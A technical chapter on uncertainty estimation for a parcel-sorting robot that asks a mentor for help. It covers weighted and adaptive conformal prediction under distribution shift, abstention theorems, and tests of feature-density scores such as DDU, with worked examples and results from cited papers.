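A conformal threshold is the same for every input, so sets can grow for unfamiliar inputs only if the score makes them. For numerical predictions, Angelopoulos and Bates describe a simple way to use any positive uncertainty measure $u(x)$. The score is the prediction's error divided by $u(x)$, and the interval for a new input is

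$$f(x) \pm \hat q\, u(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is the prediction. A robot that estimates weights could use the Mahalanobis distance of a parcel's features as $u$. In the earlier example with ten features, a battery envelope would get an interval about three times as wide as a typical parcel's. But a parcel whose features fell exactly on the mean would get an interval of zero width, however large the error.

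*Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (2025) uses a Bayesian model of the errors instead. It splits the calibration data in two and uses the first part to compute a posterior over models of how the original score varies with the input. A candidate answer's new score is the probability, averaged over this posterior, that the original score for that input would be no larger than the candidate's. The second part of the data sets the threshold in the usual way, so average coverage holds even if the Bayesian model is wrong.

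Suppose that for a familiar parcel, every plausible model implies weight errors with a standard deviation of 100 grams. For an unfamiliar parcel, models with half of the posterior probability imply a standard deviation of 100 grams, and the rest imply 1 kilogram. If the calibrated threshold is 0.9, the interval extends about 160 grams either way for the familiar parcel and about 1.3 kilograms for the unfamiliar one. A robot that asks for help when the interval is too wide would ask about the unfamiliar parcel. If the engineers later repeat the procedure with more labelled parcels of that kind, the posterior can narrow and the robot can stop asking. Recalibrating a density alone does not achieve this.

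## Keeping a conformal guarantee when inputs shift

An agent that asks for help tends to break the exchangeability assumption. Its mistakes can change what arrives next, and its new labels are a biased sample because the operator supplies one only when the robot asks. To limit wrong actions, engineers need to know how often the robot errs on parcels that score below the threshold, but it never asks about those parcels. A new kind of parcel also changes the mix, so the guarantee lapses in the situation a novelty score is meant for.

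Suppose padded envelopes make up 10 percent of parcels, and boxes the rest, when engineers calibrate for 90 percent coverage. The prediction sets contain the right chute for 95 percent of boxes and 45 percent of envelopes, which averages to 90 percent. Before a holiday, envelopes rise to half of all parcels. Coverage falls to 70 percent, even though neither boxes nor envelopes have become harder to sort.

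Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, measured a drop in coverage under shifted inputs, using 1,503 recordings of noise from aircraft wing sections. They predicted the sound level from five other measurements, with a coverage target of 90 percent. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, coverage averaged 90.2 percent on ordinary test cases. It fell to 82.2 percent when they sampled test cases to favor low frequencies and high values of one airflow measurement.

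### Reweighting the calibration data

Both examples are cases of covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input stays as likely as before. Tibshirani and colleagues repair the guarantee with the ratio

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{density of new inputs at } x}{\text{density of calibration inputs at } x}.$$

Each calibration score gets a share of the total weight in proportion to its $w$. The new input gets a share too, and its score is treated as infinite because its right answer is still unknown. The threshold is the lowest score for which the shares of all scores at or below it add up to at least $1-\alpha$.

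In the holiday example, $w$ is $0.5/0.1 = 5$ for envelopes and $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ for boxes, so each envelope in the log counts nine times as much as a box. The threshold rises until average coverage over the new mix returns to 90 percent. On the wing data, weighting by the true ratio brought coverage to 90.8 percent.

Weighting reduces the effective sample size, which a common rule of thumb estimates as $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$. By this rule, a log of 900 boxes and 100 envelopes counts as about 360 parcels, so coverage varies more from one calibration set to the next. Guarantees for a particular calibration set can be much more pessimistic than the rule suggests. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example with a ratio of about 21 in one region and 0.99 elsewhere. Any bound that scales with the largest ratio reduces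 the effective size of the calibration set by a factor of about 21, whereas the rule of thumb reduces it by only about a sixth.

If the new input's own share of the total weight exceeds $\alpha$, no finite threshold is high enough, so the set contains every chute and the robot asks for help. With 1,000 calibration parcels whose weights average 1 and a coverage target of 90 percent, this happens when $w(x)$ is above 111. Weighted conformal prediction therefore has a built-in trigger for asking about novel inputs, and its cutoff follows from the coverage target.

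### Whether feature densities can supply the ratio

Engineers with a feature density already have an estimate of the ratio's denominator, the density of the calibration inputs. They can estimate the numerator, the density of new inputs, from unlabelled parcels, since the robot photographs every one. However, the theorem requires the calibration data to have some density wherever new inputs can fall. If the log contains no battery envelopes, the true ratio for them is infinite. A Gaussian density is never zero, so the estimated ratio is finite, but it depends on the shape of the Gaussian's tail, where there are no data to check it.

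The estimated ratio can be badly wrong. In the example of parcels whose features form a ring, a round tin lies in the empty centre. If the log has no tins and 1 percent of new parcels are tins, fitting one Gaussian to the old features and one to the new gives a ratio of 1.01 at the centre, so the robot treats the tin as an ordinary parcel. Familiar parcels can also get the wrong weight. If 1 percent of new parcels are battery envelopes that lie ten standard deviations out in a ten-feature space, an ordinary parcel three standard deviations out in the same direction gets a weight of about 8, when its true weight is 0.99.

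Tibshirani and colleagues avoid fitting densities by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and using its odds that an input is new, $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$, as the weight. Logistic regression and a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) both gave 91.0 percent coverage on the wing data. In about 2 percent of cases, though, the random forest gave a probability of 1 that an input was new, which made the weight infinite. To avoid numerical problems, they kept its probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. If the old and new samples are equally large, this caps the ratio at 99, just below the 111 that would make the parcel robot ask. The robot could then act alone even when the classifier had given a probability of 1 that the parcel was new.

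No estimator helps if the network has discarded the battery mark. Suppose the share of padded envelopes with a mark rises from 1 percent to 20 percent. Only the mix of images has changed, but marked and unmarked envelopes have the same features, so an envelope with those features now belongs in the hazard chute 20 times as often. The theorem doesn't cover a change in how often each answer is right for the same features.

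Even with good features, the ratio of two high-dimensional densities is difficult to estimate. When a simpler variable causes the shift, Tibshirani and colleagues suggest using that variable to compute the weights. For example, if only the customers' shares of the stream have changed, and each customer's parcels look the same as before, engineers can weight each parcel by its customer's new share divided by the old one. This doesn't work for a customer who first appears after calibration.

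### Adjusting the threshold after every answer

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the data change continually and in any way at all. They don't estimate the shift. Instead, they replace the error level $\alpha$ with a moving level $\alpha_t$ and correct it after each step:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if it didn't. The step size $\gamma$ was 0.005 in their experiments.

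Suppose the target is 90 percent coverage and $\alpha_t$ is 0.1. A miss changes it to $0.1 + 0.005 \times (0.1 - 1) = 0.0955$. With 999 calibration scores, the threshold moves from the 900th smallest to the 905th, so later sets are slightly larger. A hit changes $\alpha_t$ to 0.1005. If a sudden shift makes every set wrong, $\alpha_t$ falls below zero after 23 misses in a row, and the sets then contain every chute.

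The proof needs no assumption about the data. Once $\alpha_t$ is below zero, the set contains everything and can't miss, so the next step raises $\alpha_t$ again. Above 1, the set is empty and must miss. The level therefore stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$, and adding up the updates gives

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T e_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

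For these settings the right-hand side is $181/T$, so over a million steps the number of misses is within 181 of 100,000. Those misses can include all 1,000 battery envelopes.

The bound also keeps misses from becoming too rare, so even a robot that always ranks the right chute first must keep asking for help. Its sets can miss only by being empty, and an empty set makes the robot ask. Since 10 percent of sets must miss in the long run, the robot will keep asking about at least one parcel in ten.

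Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock volatility and on a replay of the 2020 US election night, with about 3,000 counties reporting in order by time zone. Coverage dropped sharply with a fixed level when the time zone changed, but stayed near 90 percent with the adaptive level. A larger step size $\gamma$ makes the method react faster but the sets more erratic. Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), criticizes part of the original theory for assuming that the model and reference scores stay fixed, when both should be updated with recent data after a shift. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) lists four later methods that address the choice of step size and proposes another way to speed up adaptation.

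### When the mentor answers only on request

The update needs the right answer at every step, but a mentor supplies it only some of the time. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, change the update to allow for this. Let $o_t$ be 1 if feedback arrives and 0 otherwise, and let $p_t$ be the probability that it arrives. The score threshold $q_t$ then follows

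$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \frac{\gamma}{p_t}\,(e_t - \alpha)\,o_t.$$

With $\gamma = 0.01$ and feedback on a tenth of steps, an observed miss raises the threshold by 0.09, compared with 0.009 under full feedback. The updates are larger but rarer, so their average effect is the same.

The formula requires $p_t$ to be above zero at every step. A robot that asks only when a score is high has $p_t = 0$ for all other parcels, so it never learns about its confident mistakes. Randomly checking 1 percent of those parcels would solve this and would add up to 10,000 requests in a million steps. Plaut and colleagues' agent asks at random for much the same reason.

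Zhao and colleagues state their coverage bound for every run, but it can hold only on average over the random feedback. With scores between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 1$ and $p_t = 0.1$, the bound implies that the error rate after 20 steps is within 0.55 of its target. But there is a 12 percent chance that no feedback arrives in those steps. If none arrives and the threshold starts at 0, the sets can miss every time, which would put the error rate 0.9 above a target of 0.1.

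In the main simulation, a robot moved a cup to a place that a simulated expert preferred. The expert gave feedback at random on 20 percent of steps, and the robot could ask for more when its prediction interval was wide. When the expert switched to a different place, feedback to the conformal robot rose from about 20 percent of steps to about 60 percent. Feedback stayed near 30 percent for a robot that relied on disagreement among an ensemble of networks. The conformal robot's intervals missed the expert's action at most 40 percent of the time, while the ensemble's miss rate peaked at 100 percent. When the robot's starting position changed instead, the conformal method did about as well as its competitors. Its advantage therefore came from detecting a change in the right actions, which can't be detected from the density of inputs.

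The team then had a real robot arm wipe a line off a whiteboard, with an expert who switched from straight strokes to zigzags. The conformal robot again asked for help much more often after the switch, while the ensemble's requests rose only slightly. In both experiments, the researchers hand-tuned the interval width that triggered a request. As with other conformal methods, the theorem doesn't limit the number of requests.

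### Calibrating the decision itself

A robot can also adjust its behaviour directly, without prediction sets. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, use one number $\lambda_t$ to set how boldly the agent acts. After each step, the agent observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and updates

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\varepsilon - \ell_t).$$

They assume that some cautious setting $\lambda^{\text{safe}}$ brings the average loss down to the target $\varepsilon$ within $K$ steps. The average loss after $t$ steps is then at most

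$$\varepsilon + \frac{(\lambda_1 - \lambda^{\text{safe}})/\eta + K}{t}.$$

An agent with a reliable mentor meets the assumption easily, because it can always ask. For the parcel robot, let $\lambda_t$ be the trigger's threshold for a novelty score between 0 and 1, and let the loss be 1 for a misrouted parcel and 0 otherwise. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $\eta = 0.01$ and a starting threshold of 0.5, each mistake lowers the threshold by 0.00999 and every other step raises it by 0.00001. The robot misroutes at most 1,051 parcels in a million steps, regardless of which parcels arrive or how poor the score is. That limit would still allow it to misroute all 1,000 battery envelopes. The threshold also keeps rising until mistakes happen, so the method is unsuitable when a single mistake can start a fire. The method requires someone to report misrouted parcels.

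Lekeufack and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot that crossed a plaza among recorded pedestrians. The controller adjusted the penalty for being near people so that the robot's distance from the nearest person would average at least two metres. A competing robot used adaptive conformal inference to draw prediction sets around pedestrians and planned a path around the sets.

| Method | Time to cross | Average distance | Closest distance | Collision? |
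|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for being near people | 8.6 s | 4.1 m | 0.16 m | Yes |
| Adaptive prediction sets, step size 0.1 | 24.7 s | 4.8 m | 0.79 m | Yes |
| Controller, $\eta = 50$ | 20.0 s | 3.3 m | 0.61 m | Yes |
| Controller, $\eta = 100$ | 17.4 s | 3.8 m | 1.14 m | No |
| Controller, $\eta = 1{,}000$ | 16.2 s | 3.6 m | 1.27 m | No |
| Fixed large penalty | Never arrived | 6.3 m | 2.27 m | No |

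The prediction sets grew after any wrong forecast, even about a distant pedestrian, and often left the robot nowhere to go. The controller, by contrast, did not react to errors that didn't affect the robot's path. With $\eta = 50$, however, the robot collided with a pedestrian even though its average distance stayed well above the target. These results come from a single video.

### Abstaining when the inputs can be anything

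A guarantee on the long-run average error rate allows a burst of errors after each shift. Other theoretical work limits errors on arbitrary new inputs by letting the learner decline to answer, but it requires assumptions about the rule to be learned.

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) assume that the true rule belongs to a class of yes-or-no rules with a finite VC dimension $d$. The learner has $n$ labelled familiar examples and, before it answers anything, sees a batch of $n$ unlabelled test inputs, which an adversary may have chosen.

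1. Train a rule $h$ on the labelled examples.
2. Look for a rival rule in the class that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch.
3. Decline to answer wherever $h$ and the rival disagree.
4. Repeat with the remaining inputs until no such rival exists.

If $h$ were wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch, counting only errors on inputs the learner still answers, the true rule would itself be a rival, so the search couldn't have stopped. Because the learner never declines a training example, it seldom declines other familiar inputs. With a suitable $\varepsilon$, the error rate on the batch and the rate of needless requests are both at most about $\sqrt{(2d/n)\log_2 2n}$ with high probability. For $d = 10$, the bound is 17 percent with 10,000 examples and 2 percent with a million.

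This method can miss rare hazards too. Battery envelopes make up 0.1 percent of the batch, so a rival that differs from $h$ only on them disagrees with it on at most 0.1 percent of parcels, well below a 2 percent cut-off. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.05 percent would catch most of them, but with a million examples the theorem would then allow needless requests for help on 84 percent of familiar parcels.

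The unlabelled batch is essential because one strange input can look normal by itself and become suspicious only as part of a cluster. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) credits Goldwasser and colleagues with a proof that learners need unlabelled test inputs. In their experiment, they trained networks on eight lower-case letters, then tested them on a mixture that included thousands of near-copies of letters that a classifier had misread. SelectiveNet, which decides when to abstain using familiar data alone, had an error rate of 77 percent on this mixture and 0.8 percent on a mixture with capital letters. A simple classifier trained to distinguish the test batch from the training data could keep both errors and needless requests for help low in both cases. Tibshirani and colleagues use the same kind of classifier to estimate weights. A robot that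 must choose a chute before the next parcel arrives has no batch to inspect, though engineers could review each work shift's inputs this way afterwards.

In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023), inputs arrive one at a time instead of in a batch. Familiar inputs come from a fixed distribution, and an adversary can insert any others. The learner is penalized for every mistake and for every request for help on a familiar input, but not for requests on inserted inputs.

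If parcels are hazardous when heavier than $w$, a robot that asks only about weights between the heaviest known safe parcel and the lightest known hazardous one makes no mistakes. The $n$th familiar parcel can fall into that gap only if its weight is the closest to $w$ so far from above or below, which has probability at most $2/n$. Over a million steps, this adds up to at most about 28 needless requests on average. The adversary can still place every inserted parcel in the gap, so the total number of requests has no useful limit. Those requests also count in knows-what-it-knows learning, so this rule can't be learned in that framework.

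For richer classes, asking whenever the surviving rules disagree is too cautious. Goel and colleagues instead use the probability that the surviving rules can still label $k$ random familiar inputs in every possible way. The learner asks if each possible answer to the new input would leave at least 60 percent of this probability. Otherwise it picks the answer that would leave more. A mistake then removes over 40 percent of the probability, so there can't be many. On average, the learner makes about $d^2 \ln T$ mistakes and at most $6d$ needless requests. For $d = 10$ and a million steps, that is roughly 1,400 mistakes and at most 60 needless requests.

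This algorithm requires the distribution of familiar inputs, which a feature density is supposed to approximate. But it uses the distribution to measure how much the surviving rules could still disagree, and low density at an input doesn't by itself cause a request for help. The theorem also assumes that the distribution is exactly right.

*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) removes that assumption but gives considerably weaker guarantees. For any $a$ between 0 and 1/3, it limits the learner to about $T^{3a}$ mistakes and about $d^2T^{1-a}$ needless requests, ignoring logarithms. With $a = 1/6$ and a million steps, the limits are 1,000 mistakes and $100{,}000\,d^2$ needless requests, so the second is useful only for very simple rules or much longer runs. The paper also proves that for some classes with $d = 1$, every learner must sometimes make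 at least $T^a/32$ mistakes or $T^{1-a}/2$ needless requests, for each $a$ between 0 and 1.

Their general result requires the adversary to fix its inputs in advance. If a robot's mistakes change its later inputs, the adversary is adaptive, and they have guarantees only for structured classes such as linear rules. It is an open question whether every class with finite VC dimension is learnable in this setting. The feedback also differs from a mentor's, because Yu and Blanchard's learner and Goel and colleagues' learner both need labels after they act but not when they abstain.

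### What familiar data cannot reveal

These results may seem to conflict with a theorem in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022). The theorem concerns learners that train only on familiar data and must both classify familiar inputs and flag novel ones. In general, no such learner can approach the best possible performance for every combination of familiar and novel distributions, however much data it has. Learning becomes possible under additional conditions on the distributions and the class of rules.

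Suppose white boxes make up 20 percent of familiar parcels, and half of future parcels are novel. In one world, the novel parcels are all green tubes, so the robot should accept white boxes. In the other, they are white boxes with dangerous contents that the camera can't see, so it should flag all white boxes. The training data are identical in both worlds. If the robot flags white boxes with probability $q$, its error rate exceeds the best possible by at least $10q$ percentage points in the first world and $40(1-q)$ in the second. The larger of these is at least 8 points for any $q$.

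The abstention theorems avoid this obstacle partly because they let a learner miss a novel input as long as it answers correctly, and the true rule gives the same label to inputs that look the same. The learners also have more information. Goldwasser and colleagues' learner sees the new inputs before deciding, and Goel and colleagues' learner receives labels as it goes. A feature density with a fixed threshold uses only the familiar data, so whether it detects novel parcels depends on which ones arrive.

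## Testing a feature-density score before relying on it

Before the robot starts work, engineers can check whether the features keep different situations apart, whether the feature-density score falls as labelled examples accumulate, whether it picks out mistakes, and whether an agent that uses it asks for help at the right moments. The order matters because, if the network has discarded the battery mark, engineers can get good results from the later tests on ordinary parcels and still learn nothing about battery envelopes.

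### Distance test: do different situations stay apart?

The engineers photograph an unmarked padded envelope twice, stick a battery mark on it and photograph it again. They run all three images through the network and compare the features. Adding the mark should change the features much more than retaking the photograph does. If both change them about equally, the network's features don't distinguish the marked envelope from the unmarked one.

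Repeating this for many envelopes gives an estimate of $c$, the constant that limits how much the network may shrink a distance that matters. The estimate can be too high but not too low, because an unphotographed pair may lie closer together.

Training can actively cause feature collapse. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, study networks whose last layer is a Gaussian process, trained together with the features. Besides rewarding a good fit, the training objective penalizes $\log\det(K + \sigma^2 I)$, where $K$ holds the kernel values among the training inputs and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. For two inputs with kernel value $k$, the determinant is

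$$(1+\sigma^2)^2 - k^2.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, it falls from 1.21 when the two sets of features are far apart to 0.21 when they coincide. Training therefore pulls features together unless the labels require them to be apart. In a toy problem with two classes in a plane, an unconstrained network mapped the whole plane onto a line, and a point from an empty region was mapped onto one of the classes.

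The usual remedy combines residual connections with spectral normalization. A residual layer adds a correction to its input, turning $x$ into $x + g(x)$. Spectral normalization limits how much a layer's weights can stretch any difference between two inputs. If $g$ stretches differences by a factor of at most $\kappa < 1$, then by the triangle inequality

$$(1-\kappa)\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert (x+g(x)) - (x'+g(x'))\rVert \;\le\; (1+\kappa)\lVert x-x'\rVert,$$

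because the correction can cancel at most a share $\kappa$ of the original difference. These factors multiply from layer to layer. With $\kappa = 0.5$ and 12 layers, the network may shrink one distance by a factor of 4,096 and stretch another by a factor of 130. That satisfies the distance condition on paper, but the resulting limits on harm and requests would be useless.

In practice, even this guarantee is missing. Mukhoti and colleagues and van Amersfoort and colleagues both set the limit on the weights to 3, which van Amersfoort and colleagues chose as the lowest value that didn't noticeably reduce accuracy. With $\kappa$ above 1, the lower bound is negative and rules nothing out. A layer could learn $g(x) = -x$ along the direction that encodes the battery mark and erase the mark. The limit also doesn't cover some other parts of the network. Batch normalization, a rescaling step inside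 most image networks, had stretching factors of up to about 12 in ordinary trained networks. Van Amersfoort and colleagues extended the limit to this step, but they acknowledge that the layers that reduce image resolution still break the condition, so their uncertainty estimates have no guarantee.

Even a perfect bound would preserve distances that don't reflect which changes matter. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that spectral normalization ties feature distance to Euclidean distance between inputs, which for camera images is computed from differences in pixel values. In a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, a battery mark that changes 25 pixels by 0.5 moves the image by 2.5. A lamp that brightens every pixel by 0.05 moves it by 5. A network that preserved these distances exactly would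 place the marked envelope closer to the unmarked one than to the same marked envelope under a brighter lamp.

The published ablations measure collapse indirectly, by how well density separates two datasets. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with and without each ingredient. VGG-16 is an older design without residual connections.

| Network | Spectral normalization | AUROC against house numbers | AUROC against CIFAR-100 |
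|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network | Yes | 97.9% | 91.3% |
| Wide residual network | No | 96.1% | 90.9% |
| VGG-16 | Yes | 89.6% | 86.4% |
| VGG-16 | No | 89.3% | 86.6% |

Residual connections seem to matter much more than the limit on stretching, although VGG-16 differs in other ways and classifies less accurately. The limit made a larger difference for networks trained on CIFAR-100. When the density was used to tell CIFAR-100 images from another collection of small photographs, the limit raised its AUROC from 78.1 to 83.1 percent. Without the limit, the density did worse than the classifier's entropy, which reached 81.5 percent.

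Van Amersfoort and colleagues report a larger contrast. One Gaussian-process method had an AUROC of 0.959 with the constraints and 0.498, no better than chance, without them. Another method's AUROC fell from 0.958 to 0.876. But their unconstrained networks were also VGG networks, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from removing the constraints.

Feature density gives weaker results on harder images. Mukhoti and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet against photographs selected because they fool classifiers, and the density score reached an AUROC of only 59 to 63 percent in residual networks. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) ran a broad comparison under a common protocol. "Near" datasets resemble the training images more than "far" ones do. SNGP is a network with spectral normalization and an approximate Gaussian process as its last layer.

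| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| DUQ | not listed | not listed | 0.857 | 0.902 |
| SNGP | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |

DDU beats the plain network on CIFAR-10 but loses to it by almost ten points on the near ImageNet datasets. A battery envelope is a near case, since it differs from an ordinary padded envelope only in a small patch. An engineer who had read only the CIFAR-10 columns would wrongly expect DDU to do better than the plain network on battery envelopes.

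Plotting histograms of the densities of familiar and novel inputs is a quick but partial check for feature collapse, where a novel input gets exactly the same features as a familiar one. The two inputs would then have the same density, so if the histograms don't overlap, none of the novel inputs tested has collapsed in this way. Mukhoti and colleagues note that overlap doesn't prove collapse. The round tin in the middle of the ring, for example, had distinct features but an ordinary-looking density.

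If the distance test fails, the engineers need different features. Postels and colleagues describe several ways to make a network keep information that its task doesn't need, such as training it to reconstruct the image from its features or to tell individual images apart. These methods don't depend on a chosen distance between inputs. They also don't ensure that the battery mark changes the features by much, because a network could store it in a feature that barely varies, so the engineers have to repeat the test afterwards. Once it succeeds, they can replace the density with the distance to the nearest recorded parcel that the mentor sent to the proposed chute. Under local generalization, this restores the limit on the harm that each mistake can do.

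### Data-growth test: does the score fall where examples accumulate?

Engineers can refit the score on nested subsets of a log, for example 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 parcels, and plot the score of one particular battery envelope against subset size. If the subsets contain battery envelopes, the score should fall below the threshold once there are enough of them. If it stays flat instead, the robot will keep asking for help endlessly. Engineers also need to repeat the test with subsets that contain no battery envelopes, where the score should stay high however many ordinary parcels are added. If it falls, the robot will stop asking about something it has never seen.

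The published evidence on DDU comes closest to the first curve. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on growing subsets of CIFAR-10 and measured the average log density of the test images. It rose from −1,715 with 10 percent of the data to −1,290 with 20 percent and −325 with all of it. They interpret this as epistemic uncertainty falling with more data. This rise seems to contradict the earlier argument that a density settles at a constant.

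A simpler explanation for part of the rise is that a covariance matrix fitted to few examples makes new points look too distant. Their network produces 512 features. If these were normally distributed, the squared distance of a new image from its class mean would average about 1,050 with 1,000 examples per class and 570 with 5,000, then level off at 512. The density therefore improves with more data only until the matrix is accurate. With 1 percent of a dataset of clean and ambiguous digits, the average log density was about $-3 \times 10^{14}$, probably because the matrix had almost no spread in some directions.

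They also retrained the network on each subset, so the features changed between measurements. If all 512 features shrank by 10 percent, every log density would rise by 54 even if the network had learned nothing. Freezing the network avoids this problem. If engineers must retrain, they can compare the envelope's score with the percentiles of held-out ordinary parcels. An average over test images can't replace the two curves, because it hides what happens to rare inputs.

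SNGP fails on the second curve. Its last layer approximates a Gaussian process by linear regression on a fixed number of wave-shaped functions of the features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained it on a one-dimensional problem with a gap in the data. With 1,000 examples, SNGP was very uncertain in the gap. With a million, it was as confident there as anywhere else, because the data had fixed every weight in the regression. Their method, DUE, uses a different approximation and stayed uncertain in the gap at both sizes.

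This is a warning about the regression width, the natural repair for a density that doesn't shrink. *Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty**, give its average for Bayesian linear regression with $d$ uncorrelated features:

$$\frac{d}{\sigma_0^{-2} + N\sigma^{-2}},$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the prior variance of each weight, $\sigma^2$ the noise variance and $N$ the number of examples. With ten features and both variances equal to 1, it falls from about 0.1 at 99 examples to 0.01 at 999. This restores the limit on the number of requests. But in the earlier example, a battery envelope had a leverage of 0.101 after 1,000 ordinary parcels, and after 100,000 it would be 0.001 without a single envelope in the data. The width is suitable only if the engineers believe that ordinary parcels really do determine the answer for envelopes. If they don't,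 they need a score based on distance or on a kernel that stays uncertain far from the data.

A common alternative to density is the disagreement among an ensemble of networks, usually measured as mutual information, which is the average divergence of each network's prediction from the mean prediction. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) derives that, in large samples, this quantity falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples. Fellaji and colleagues prove that, for an exact Bayesian posterior, new data can't raise the mutual information on average.

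Average disagreement should fall as training data grows, but in trained networks it often doesn't. Fellaji and colleagues trained small networks on nested subsets, from 0.5 percent of the available data up to all of it, and counted how often the average disagreement fell at the next larger subset. For an ensemble of ten networks, it fell every time on handwritten digits and 88 percent of the time on house numbers, but only 42 percent of the time on CIFAR-10. Since the exact posterior follows the expected pattern, they attribute the failures to how poorly the trained networks approximate it.

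The problem is worst when data are scarce. Networks that have learned little may all give similar, vague predictions, and their agreement can be mistaken for knowledge. Fellaji and colleagues fixed this by giving each member of the ensemble a slight preference for a different class, equivalent to one fake example for every 20 real ones, so that the members disagree when they have no data. This raised the share of correct changes on CIFAR-10 from 42 to 98 percent.

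Disagreement can also change for reasons unrelated to data. A more flexible network has more ways to fit the same examples, so its epistemic uncertainty ought to be higher. For ordinary ensembles, Fellaji and colleagues found the opposite in at least 82 percent of comparisons on every dataset. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) suggests that this may happen because a large model acts like an average over many smaller ones. If single predictions vary by 0.2, averages of 100 independent predictions vary by only 0.02, so several such averages agree almost everywhere, including far from the data. The paper shows this with random forests, which agreed more as each forest got more trees. An engineer who installs a larger network and keeps the old threshold could therefore get fewer requests for help, even though the robot was trained on no additional data.

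Posterior Network, or PostNet, multiplies each class's density at an input by the number of training examples in that class, so that the result acts like a count of similar examples. Hofman and colleagues found that it distinguished novel images from ImageNet images with an AUROC of only 0.547 for near datasets and 0.564 for far ones. A score can therefore depend on sample size in the right way and still fail to recognize unfamiliar inputs.

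### Error test: does the score pick out mistakes?

Engineers need parcels whose correct chutes are known. They let the robot choose chutes without help, rank the parcels by score and compute the error rate in each tenth of the list. The rate should rise with the score. They then repeat the measurement with rain, dimmer lamps or a different camera. A threshold chosen in good conditions remains valid only if parcels with the same score still have about the same error rate as before.

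Detecting novelty is easier, because it needn't involve the robot's decisions at all. Imagine two robots, one that sorts perfectly in dim light and one that sorts at random. A detector of dim images would have the same AUROC for both, but its alarms would be useless to the first. Postels and colleagues make this argument for measuring whether uncertainty tracks performance as conditions change, which they call calibration. (The term is looser here than the agreement between stated and actual error rates.)

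One study tested DDU, DUQ, SNGP and a density method whose network also learns to reconstruct its input, along with ensembles and other baselines. The tasks included classifying corrupted images and labelling every pixel of a street scene, both with artificial corruption and with changing conditions in a driving simulator. The single-network methods detected novel data well, but they were poorly calibrated under these shifts, which made them less useful in practice. Some ways of regularizing the features were only weakly related to detection or calibration performance, so increasing the regularization does not reliably improve either.

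The problem extends beyond density scores. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) warned that adjusting probabilities on familiar data can work well on such data but fail after even a mild change in the inputs.

Density can do better when the data has not shifted. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation* (Mukhoti, van Amersfoort and colleagues, 2021) computed a DDU score for every pixel of everyday photographs. At most thresholds, the score flagged wrong pixels and accepted right ones more reliably than entropy, an ensemble of three networks, or dropout, which makes repeated predictions with random parts of the network switched off. DDU took 0.26 seconds per image, compared with 0.88 for the ensemble and 1.58 for dropout. In one photograph, density was low across the whole of a large patch that the network had mislabelled, while entropy was high only at the patch's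 edges.

A density score can also miss mistakes caused by ambiguous inputs. A parcel with a smeared address can have ordinary features, and Mukhoti and colleagues found that the densities of ambiguous and clear digits overlap. DDU therefore uses the classifier's entropy to detect ambiguity and reserves density for novelty. Under DUQ, an ambiguous input looks novel because it lies between two centroids and appears far from both. A robot using a DUQ score would treat a smeared address as something new and could keep asking about it forever.

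The Gaussians also imply a probability for each class, so they could supply both kinds of uncertainty, but these probabilities can be less well calibrated than those from the usual last layer. The Gaussians that best describe where the features lie generally aren't those that best predict the class. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, accuracy was nearly the same, at 95.9 percent with the Gaussians and 96.0 percent with the last layer. But the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.1 percentage points with the Gaussians, compared with 2.2 with the last layer.

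The comparison by Hofman and colleagues includes a test that measures errors when a method may decline its most uncertain cases. On ImageNet, DDU scores 0.928 and the plain network 0.927, where 1 would mean no errors at any rejection rate. This test ranks DDU's cases by the classifier's entropy, so the near tie is not evidence about the density score, although the row label "DDU" could suggest that it is.

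If a score ranks mistakes as more uncertain than correct actions but its values mean little on their own, engineers can still use a conformal threshold to guarantee a limit on the average share of wrong actions. They have to reweight or repeat the calibration if the data distribution shifts.

### Request test: does the agent ask at the right times?

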